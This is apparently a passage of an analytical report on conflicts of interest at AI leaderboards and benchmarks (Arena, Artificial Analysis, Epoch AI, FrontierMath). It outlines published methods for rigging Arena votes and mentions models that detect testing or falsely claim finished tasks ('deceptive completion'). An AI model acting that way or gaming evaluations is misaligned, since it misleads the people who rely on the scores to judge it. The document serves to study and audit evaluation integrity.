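According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive also acknowledges that the revenue depends on consumption and doesn't recur automatically. A lab that dislikes its ranking can therefore order fewer tests next month without breaking a contract, which gives large customers more leverage than an annual subscription would. Arena has leverage too, because each lab wants to know how its next model will do with Arena's voters, and no other company has those voters.

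When it launched the service, LMArena made four promises:

- Neutrality: every model, released or not, goes through the same method, with "no preferential treatment".
- Breadth: a "sizable portion" of the sampling goes to public and open-source models.
- Openness: key datasets and basic research stay public.
- Access: open-model developers and nonprofits get flexible prices.

The first promise is the strongest, and LMArena added that it would hold "regardless of any commercial interest". But it is mainly about method and doesn't limit how many private tests one lab can buy. The second promise includes no figure, and a sizable portion could mean half of all battles or a fifth, so nobody could say whether Arena had broken it.

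Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes the same arrangement at a smaller company. Design Arena ranks models by users' votes on the models' designs, and its main paying customers are the labs whose models it ranks. It sells them access, performance data and data licences. Sacra argues that the business works only if these sales stay separate from how the site distributes prompts, collects votes and calculates scores. Arena also needs this separation because its paid and public products use the same stream of votes.

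### Arena's investors and the labs they own

Arena has raised $450 million in three rounds. According to the research firm Sacra, Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led a $100 million seed round in May 2025. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Arena's law firm, names Felicis and UC Investments as leaders of the January round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures then led the $200 million October round.

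Several of these firms have also bought shares in companies that Arena ranks:

- Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025 and was an early investor in Mistral, the French developer.
- Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI in 2019, before any other venture capital firm.
- Andreessen Horowitz led a large round for Mistral in 2023 and joined one for xAI in 2024.
- Salesforce Ventures, which joined Arena's October round, has invested in Anthropic.

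So the two leaders of the October round had stakes in rival labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each has a reason to object if the other asks Arena to favour its lab. This gives much less protection to labs in which neither firm has invested. Both firms could agree, for example, that Google's models should get fewer battles. But a Google model led Arena's text leaderboard in November, so any attempt to hold Google back had not kept it out of first place.

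The new investors' holdings are also small. If the $3.1 billion valuation includes the new money, the October investors together bought about 6.5% of Arena, compared with Meta's 49% of Scale. Lightspeed's *Arena* page lists three Lightspeed partners as the investment team and Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica as Arena's leaders. Funding announcements don't show personal ties like those of Stoica, the chairman, who also co-founded Databricks, a data company that released its own language model, DBRX, in 2024.

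A made-up example shows how an investor's interests can conflict. Suppose a fund owns 3% of Arena, worth $93 million, and 0.5% of a $500 billion lab, worth $2.5 billion. A rigged ranking that raised the lab's value by 1% would earn the fund $25 million. If the public found out and Arena became worthless, the fund would lose $93 million. Ignoring any damage to the lab, the fund could expect to profit only if the chance of discovery was below about 27%. Since outsiders can't see most of what Arena does, a dishonest investor might well think the chance was lower. The investor would also need Arena's managers to cooperate, but they own shares in Arena and would have far more to lose from its collapse.

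### A neutral third party with an alignment ranking

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Arena's October funding announcement as saying that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena also said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it is taking on this role.

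Arena introduced the Alignment Index alongside the funding. It ranks models by how well they keep to what users want. Arena looks for models that take actions nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't, which it calls "deceptive completion". In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, and Claude Fable was ninth.

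This index depends more on Arena's neutrality than the vote-based text leaderboard does, because someone has to define what counts as a fault. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent also deletes an old file that the repair has made useless. The deletion could reasonably count as an unrequested action or as part of the job. That choice could raise or lower the rank of every model that tends to clean up in this way. The labs that make these models also buy evaluations from Arena, and they can use a good safety rank in advertising and with regulators and cautious business customers.

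The preliminary ranking is poor evidence of bias in either direction. Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI, whose models did well, but Lightspeed, which led the same round, had backed Anthropic, whose models did worse. With enough investors, almost any ranking will favor a company that one of them has backed.

### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis started as a side project in 2023 and became Arena's main rival as a source of general rankings. It runs fixed tests and combines the scores into an index, so it makes more of the decisions itself than Arena, which relies on voters. Its founders told Latent Space that its customers are businesses that subscribe to its reports on which technology to buy and AI developers that pay for private benchmarking. "No one pays to be on the website", Hill-Smith said.

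The company also has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. A lab that provides private access to a model for testing could serve a better version than its customers will get, so Artificial Analysis repeats the tests through accounts that the lab can't trace to it. According to Hill-Smith, no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results. The policy is a good check on the labs but offers no protection against the operator, which still chooses the tests and their weights.

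The set of tests in the index changes often. In January the founders planned to add GDPval-AA, their own version of OpenAI's GDPval, to the next edition. The current methodology page lists it outside the index, among the additional evaluations, and lists more than a dozen older tests in a legacy section. The company replaces tests for good reasons, mostly because models have learned to solve them. But each replacement helps some developers and hurts others, and the company has paying customers in both groups.

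Artificial Analysis lists eight backers but doesn't say how much each invested. Several have close ties to AI labs. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Charlie Songhurst joined Meta's board in 2025, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta that year to work on AI. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face. Another backer, Shawn Wang, hosted the podcast interview in which the founders explained their independence. The episode's introduction mentions Friedman and Gross's investment but not Wang's.

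Guillermo Rauch, also a backer, runs Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells AI coding tools. Vercel is a partner in a cybersecurity index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September to test whether models can find and repair weaknesses in software. Vercel contributed one of the index's three tests, and Collinear AI, a start-up, contributed another, which has 120 tasks. Artificial Analysis keeps both tests private. IBM and Nvidia, which both develop language models, gave "expert input on scope and methodology".

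Such help is useful because people who repair software for a living know what a realistic test looks like. It also gives contestants a say in two of the operator's powers, choosing tasks and keeping them secret. IBM and Nvidia could recommend tasks that suit their models, perhaps without meaning to, and a company that writes a private test knows what is in it. Artificial Analysis names all four partners and what each contributed, so a reader who sees a surprisingly high score for an Nvidia model knows to ask about Nvidia's contribution.

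Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, publishes the most detailed account of its income. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of at least $70,000. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 96% of the total value of donations with a listed amount, so Epoch relies far more on this one foundation than on donations from any AI company.

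The same page lists paid work and other collaborations, except for some engagements under $30,000. It names OpenAI for FrontierMath and two later projects, Google DeepMind and xAI for evaluations of their models, and Anthropic for a small pilot. Epoch gives no amounts for this work, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI provides 1% of its budget or 20%. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

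| Operator | Tie | Stated safeguard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (FACTS Grounding on Kaggle) | Ranks its own models | Judge models from three companies | Google's announcement |
| OpenAI (GDPval) | Ranks its own models | Expert graders who don't know whose work they see | OpenAI's paper |
| Metaculus | Enters its own bots | No prizes for house bots | Metaculus's contest rules |
| ARC Prize | Two founders also founded Ndea | Sponsor's officers and staff can't win prizes | Kaggle's standard rules |
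| Scale AI (SEAL) | Meta owns 49% | Ranks a model only on its developer's first contact with the prompts | Scale's leaderboard rules |
| Arena | Ranked labs are customers; investors own shares in labs | Same method for every model | LMArena; Sacra; *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* |
| Artificial Analysis | AI developers are customers and advisers; backers have roles at labs | No payment for listing; anonymous retests | Latent Space; Artificial Analysis |
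| Epoch AI | Paid work for several labs | Public client list; editorial independence | Epoch AI |

### What ownership records can and cannot show

Records like these are much better evidence that a tie existed on a certain date than of how strong it is now. Venture firms announce their investments but seldom disclose when they sell shares, so the record of Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment in OpenAI doesn't show how many OpenAI shares the firm held when it invested in Arena seven years later. The announcements also tend to leave out the rights that come with the shares, which matter because a 5% holder with a board seat and a veto can have more influence than a 49% holder without votes.

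Small ownership ties are common. Large pension funds and people with index funds own shares in Google's parent company, and Epoch's diversified portfolio probably gives it a tiny interest in half the companies whose models it tests. A rule that treated such holdings the same as Meta's stake in Scale would disqualify almost every operator. Ownership limits therefore need a threshold, which only works if operators disclose the size of each holding as well as the owner's name.

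The rankings alone can't show whether an operator favors its own models. OpenAI put a competitor first on GDPval and itself first on HealthBench, but an honest operator whose models are stronger in some fields than in others could report both results. A fairer comparison would look at many operators that rank their own models and check whether those models place higher on their operators' tests than on similar tests run by others. Even a clear pattern might not be evidence of bias, since a company that cares about medicine will probably both build a medical benchmark and train its models for medical work.

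## Audits of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Outsiders have collected Chatbot Arena's battles, entered test models and reanalysed its votes. Their work gives some evidence of how the operator used its powers, which ownership records can't show. Most of it dates from early 2025, when Arena was still a university project with no paid service. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, wrote in its policy that its only funding was gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits (free use of companies' models), with "no strings attached".

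### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The score came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one people could download. In a response that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 battle results and tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

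Meta advertised the score of one model and released another. This went further than best-of-N selection, in which users at least get the winning version. Arena was partly responsible, because it listed the experimental version even though its policy already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But Arena doesn't appear to have been favouring Meta, since it criticised the company publicly within days, and Meta fell 30 places after the correction.

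Arena has since tightened the rule. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, or if the model is still not publicly available two weeks after the score appears.

### Finding the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of the same month. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had released most of these records but left out the private variants. To find those, the researchers wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day.

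In each battle, the program asked both models to identify themselves. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, voted for a tie, and recorded the aliases that Arena displayed. Arena discards votes from conversations where a model reveals its identity, so the survey should hardly have affected the ratings. A model with the alias "kronus" answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta, and "enigma" named Google 220 times.

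The researchers used this method to attribute 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The method did not reveal who had made the models behind 14 aliases.

Models can misidentify themselves. In the researchers' log, several private models that called themselves ChatGPT were actually Arena's own routers, programs from a research project that pass each request to a suitable model from another company. Two of Meta's 27 attributions depend on a single answer each. A caption in the paper dates all 27 to March, but the log shows two in February battles. The true number could therefore differ by a few. LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply, and a few errors would hardly change the contrast between Meta and Reka.

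### Who could test in private

"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper, alleged that LMArena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few preferred developers test many model variants at once and reveal only the best. LMArena replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to all developers.

The 2024 policy partly supports this reply. In it, LMSYS described anonymous tests whose results went only to the developer, so a careful reader could infer that a disappointing private score would never be published. But LMSYS did not mention testing several versions in parallel, let alone 27. LMArena implicitly accepted this criticism by promising to "explicitly state" in a future version of the policy that every developer could test multiple variants.

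On preferential treatment, LMArena argued that large labs submit more models because they develop more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models since January for Cohere, the AI company that employed the lead researchers. That was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that LMArena didn't turn Cohere away, but weaker evidence of equal access. Cohere had learned about parallel testing only after contacting the organisers in November 2024 to ask why its models appeared in so few battles, and a university group that never asked would not have known about it.

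*The Leaderboard Illusion* documents that some developers used private testing far more than others and that Arena disclosed the rules poorly. It does not describe any developer whose request Arena refused, or anything Arena received in return for private tests, so it does not establish self-dealing.

### Two copies of one model

The researchers entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different aliases to measure the effect of private testing, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1,069 ±27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20 points, and said the difference was ordinary noise because the intervals overlapped.

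The difference is ordinary, since two identical models with margins like these would differ by about 14 points on average. But best-of-N selection exploits this noise, and a developer that publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 7 points on average, whether or not the intervals overlap. LMArena's objection shows that Arena measured the two copies properly, but it doesn't address the complaint that a developer could choose which score to publish.

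The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which they had judged strong candidates for release in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the margins of error were similar to those of the smaller model, the uncertainty in the difference would be about ±34 points. The 38-point gap is therefore probably more than noise, but one pair isn't enough to show how much developers typically gain.

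The paper's simulated gains are less convincing, partly because they disagree with each other:

| Simulated case | Gain according to the paper |
|---|---|
| 10 differing variants | about 100 points |
| 20 differing variants | about 50 points |
| 50 variants with a modest spread in quality | about 56 points |
| 50 identical variants | 17.7 points |

The first two figures come from the same simulation and can't both be right, because testing more variants never lowers the expected maximum. The last one rests on the same assumptions as LMArena's estimate of +11 points. It exceeds the correct average of about 14 because the researchers used a formula for the gain's upper limit to calculate the average. LMArena's estimate assumed identical models, so it gave LMArena no basis for calling the gains "minimal" when developers test versions that differ.

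### Shares of the battles

Every battle gives the developers involved a real user's request, and developers that run their own models can keep all the requests they receive. The researchers therefore used battles to estimate how much data each developer got. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% in total, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

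LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard and that the critics had left out Llama and Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, and the lower number that LMArena disputed covers only fully open-source models. LMArena's total also counts Llama as open, although Meta is one of the large companies the critics were worried about, so the 40.9% is compatible with their estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data.

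The comparison of sampling rates is less fair. For each developer, the paper reports the highest share of a day's sampled battles that any of its models reached:

| Developer | Highest daily share |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 18% |
| Reka | 3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 3% |

OpenAI's figure comes from 100 battles sampled the day after GPT-4.5's release. The model appeared in 34 of them, so the margin of error is about ±9 points. Taking the highest value also favours developers with many models, as best-of-N selection does, because more values give more chances of a high one. Google had 25 models in the main sample, while Reka had one.

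Comparing models on the same day avoids some of these problems, but large differences remain. On 19 March, Meta's unreleased "gaia" appeared in 27 of 151 sampled battles, while the Allen Institute's new OLMo 2 32B appeared in 5. On 31 January, two unreleased Google models produced 88 of the 304 answers in the sample.

LMArena said it showed the best models more often, "regardless of provider", to give users a better experience. The critics considered the uneven rates a breach of Arena's policy, but they mention in their own appendix that the policy gave new models extra battles. Arena may well have followed its policy, which helped whoever had the most new models. Cohere also benefited, as its share of the requests in the sample rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three.

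### The retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 205 of 243 models as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had almost stopped showing them to users without saying so. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. Some of those must be among the 205, because the two groups would otherwise total more than 243. The paper's percentages for each type of licence also add up to about 205 inactive models, including officially retired ones. Even if all 47 listed models are among the 205, Arena had dropped at least 158 without listing them.

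About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Older and weaker models naturally drop out sooner, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from favouritism.

Retiring some models can distort the ratings of those that remain. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, one common at first and the other common later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the early tasks but only 20% of the time on the later ones. If D retired halfway through, B ranked too high because it kept its early wins and avoided most of the later losses.

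The researchers chose these numbers to make the effect visible, but the requests on Arena did change. Russian requests, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found from real Arena votes that removing influential models could reorder many of the others. Voters may also change, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from Arena votes on models that stayed the same. A vote between two answers cancels much of this effect because the same voter judges both.

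The reweighting of votes, which Arena improved in July 2025, can't supply the battles that a retired model never fought.

### Training on Arena's data

The researchers also tested whether Arena's data helps a developer do well on Arena. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of time, varying the proportion of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests that Arena's team had selected from its users' conversations. GPT-4o judged the responses.

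| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. The critics concluded that training on the data improves a model's performance on Arena but not its general ability.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses fixed questions and no human voters. This is a fair objection to the claim of a 112% gain. An equivalent gain with live voters would raise the model by about 200 Arena points, and the experiment gives no evidence of that. The critics point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test that ranks existing models correctly can stop doing so once developers train for it.

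MMLU is also a poor control. Arena conversations may be better training data for chat in general than the data they replaced, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect that improvement. A set of conversations from another source would have been a better control.

There is some direct evidence that past requests help developers prepare for future ones. Of the requests that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, they received 7.3% again, word for word, in January 2025. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated requests, which now discards about 10% of votes. The filter limits the reward for memorising common questions, but a developer with more data can still learn what Arena's users tend to ask.

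### The critics were contestants

The audit's lead authors worked for Cohere and its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere's models competed on Arena, so the auditors also had a conflict of interest, which they disclosed. They said they started the project after noticing how rarely their own model appeared in battles. Other authors came from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT. One worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models on Arena and which the auditors listed among the disadvantaged laboratories.

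Cohere's interest as a competitor matters more for the paper's interpretations than for its counts. The researchers published the aliases and the models' answers, and invited developers to correct mistakes. The results they emphasise mostly favour Cohere's side, including the highest daily sampling rates, the 100-point gain and the 112% improvement. But an uninvolved academic would have struggled to do the same work, because Cohere needed to be a contestant to submit its own private variants and read the requests its models received.

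The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, repeats the finding of 27 private variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

### What Arena has changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. By October 2026 Arena had fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer receives the score | No |
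| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena decides, and gives examples of possible reasons | No |
| Sample models fairly, favouring pairs with uncertain results | Roughly equal rates for public models, with adjustments | Partly |
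| List every retired model | A public list | Yes |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The same document was the first to state that all developers could test multiple variants. This removed the secrecy critics had complained about but did not limit the number of variants. In its *FAQ*, Arena now presents the practice as a benefit to the public, arguing that companies would otherwise test their variants privately.

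In September 2025, the leaderboard added the promised label for provisional scores, calling it "preliminary". The label covers more models than originally promised, because it applies to every model that began as an anonymous test, even if the developer tested only one variant. It remains until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy no longer specifies how many.

Arena's sampling rule guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models and that each of the rest will include at least one. Companies can therefore privately test unreleased models in up to 80% of battles, and those models can produce up to 40% of all answers. The rule doesn't limit any one company's share of this testing.

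Arena promised in its mid-2025 policy that from July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that outsiders could reproduce the rankings. It weakened that promise in its 2026 policy, which offers only "a fraction of the data". Complete records would let outsiders check how often each public model appeared, although a developer's private variants could remain anonymous.

Arena also has wide discretion over which votes count. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after first listing the model. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. It may well have had a good one, but readers can't tell whether it would have treated another company's model the same way.

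### Manipulating the votes

A developer can also raise its model's rank by voting for it, if it can recognise the model's answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal described a method in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). The developer enters a prompt on Arena and calculates how likely its model was to write each of the two answers. If one is a clear match, the developer votes for that answer, then repeats the process.

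Any one model appears in only a small share of battles, so most attempts to rig votes for it are wasted. Min and colleagues found a more efficient approach in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). All the ratings depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's model, for instance by lowering a close rival's rating. In experiments with about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

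Arena knew about this weakness early. Huang and colleagues reported it in August 2024 and worked with Arena's team on defences for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). These included user accounts, vote limits and ways to detect malicious voters. In 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for conversations in which users ask a model's name, and began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Zhao and colleagues' method works without asking a model's name, so the filter wouldn't catch it, though the check on voting patterns might if the attacker voted often enough from one account.

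*Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November 2026, adds two methods that don't require dishonest votes. An attacker can nominate another model whose presence would improve the target's position, or submit many requests in a language that the target handles well. According to the study, its attacks are feasible on leaderboards with about 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. The text leaderboard has millions of votes and would need more manipulation, but the study found "no exponential advantage" from size.

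Other researchers have tested how few votes must be removed to change the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of the ranking. Careless voting has less effect per vote. In earlier work that the paper cites, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

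These results partly reflect how close the leading models are. If two models are almost tied, a few votes can reverse their order, and the reversal means little. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also used a stricter criterion, under which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the margins of error. Meeting this criterion took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several of the datasets it still took changes to less than 5% of the votes.

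None of these studies found that a company had rigged Arena's votes. They used simulations and historical data, partly to avoid contaminating the live rankings. But they do show how much an operator could manipulate the rankings. An outside attacker has to identify anonymous models and get past Arena's filters, whereas Arena knows which model wrote each answer, decides which models take part and writes the filters.

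Outsiders would find either kind of manipulation hard to detect. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena votes it analysed carry no voter identities, so one person may have cast many of them. Withholding identities protects users' privacy but leaves only Arena able to check for repeat voters.

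## FrontierMath and other disputes over access to test questions

Unlike Arena, fixed tests have an answer key. The best-documented dispute over access to one concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A program checks the answers, so Epoch has little discretion over grading. Epoch kept almost all the problems secret.

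### A commission with a confidentiality clause

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems after Epoch approached several possible funders. The contract barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model.

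In that announcement, on 20 December, OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them.

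Many of the mathematicians knew nothing about this. Under the contract, Epoch could tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but not which one, and it told some of them. Most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email problems to each other. After public criticism in January, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have "pushed harder" for the right to be open with them.

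According to Epoch's January statement, OpenAI owned all 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, including competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

Epoch called OpenAI's ownership typical of commissioned work, which is true of most commissions, but Epoch also presented FrontierMath as a neutral test of every company's models. Taking money from one of those companies gave Epoch a conflict of interest. Giving that company exclusive access to the answers was self-dealing, because Epoch used its control of the questions to benefit its funder. This is true whether or not OpenAI ever used the access to raise a score.

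### The promise not to train on the problems

OpenAI promised verbally not to use the problems to train its models. The promise did not rule out using them to choose between experimental versions of a model, which would have the same effect as repeated scoring. OpenAI said separately that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". It had little time to do so, because work on the problems had apparently begun only about three months before the o3 announcement.

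Both assurances still depend on OpenAI's word. Some critics urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but one contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept it.

The held-out set was supposed to provide such a check, but it didn't exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's first reply to the critics described it as if it were already in use. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's result until it had tested the model on those problems, though he personally believed the result. In its formal statement, Epoch said it was "finalizing" the set. The completed collection of 300 problems is dated 28 February 2025, so Epoch probably finished the held-out problems around then.

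In July 2025 Epoch added 50 even harder problems, called Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. It made 12 of the 350 problems public as examples. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives OpenAI's access to the other 338 as it stood in 2026:

| Group of problems | Number | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main part | 237 | Yes | Yes |
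| Tiers 1–3, held-out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, main part | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held-out | 20 | No | No |

The held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 give weaker protection than those in Tier 4, because a company that has a question but no solution can have its own mathematicians or models solve it. Even in Tier 4, the questions reach a developer whenever Epoch tests a model on the developer's servers. For example, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's computers received every question in the test. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can host, Epoch used another company's servers for data security. It can't do that with models that only their developer runs.

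### Epoch's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch published its own result on 18 April, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. The model solved about 10% of the problems, well below the 25.2% OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI had given some warning of this when it announced the model. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing on each problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The released model was also different. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had optimised it for cost and general usefulness.

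Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's o3 results and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, or more computing power. The results may also differ because OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 solutions. Even if the 290 included all 180 earlier problems and all 29 solutions were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold or the amount of computing power used.

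Epoch's score for the smaller o3-mini, 11%, was also lower than OpenAI's. A comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that OpenAI's higher score might reflect extra computing, tools or a majority vote over many attempts, and that the public probably could not get such performance from the model.

Epoch's test of o3 rules out the crudest kind of cheating, memorising the solutions, at least for the released version. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems (82%), so a model that had memorised them would have scored far above the 10% Epoch measured. The result is much weaker evidence about the version OpenAI showed in December, which Epoch didn't test.

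### Scores on visible and held-out problems

A better test compares a model's scores on problems whose solutions its developer has (the *visible* problems) with its scores on problems that the operator holds out. If the two groups are equally difficult, a model that benefited from the solutions should do better on the visible problems. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Pro (in *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.2 Pro (in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

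| Model and problems | Visible problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points |

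Epoch gave only percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the counts shown here correspond to them. The last row is the only one in which the model did better on the visible problems, which is what we would expect if access had helped. A significance test estimates how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance.

Let p be the share of all 290 problems that the model solved, which is 145/290 or 0.50. If access made no difference and the groups were equally hard, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of

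√[p × (1 − p) × (1/237 + 1/53)] = √[0.25 × 0.0231] ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. The observed gap is 10.4 points, which is 1.37 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 17% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they call a result significant, and Epoch likewise reported that the difference was not significant.

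The visible problems may still have given OpenAI an advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data are about as consistent with a slight disadvantage as with a large benefit.

In Tier 4, by contrast, OpenAI's models scored higher on the held-out problems. If access made no difference, the probability of a gap as unusual as GPT-5.4 Pro's would be 7%, and as unusual as GPT-5.2 Pro's 3%, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Access to solutions can hardly have made the models worse, so the held-out problems in Tier 4 were probably easier. The three Tier 4 results are also not fully independent, because they come from the same 48 problems and closely related models.

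Epoch correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed "no evidence of over-fitting", but comparing scores on the visible and held-out problems could miss a benefit from access to solutions if the held-out problems really were easier. Suppose a model without access would solve 15% of the visible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. If access raised the visible-problem score to 25%, that score would still be 30 points below the held-out score.

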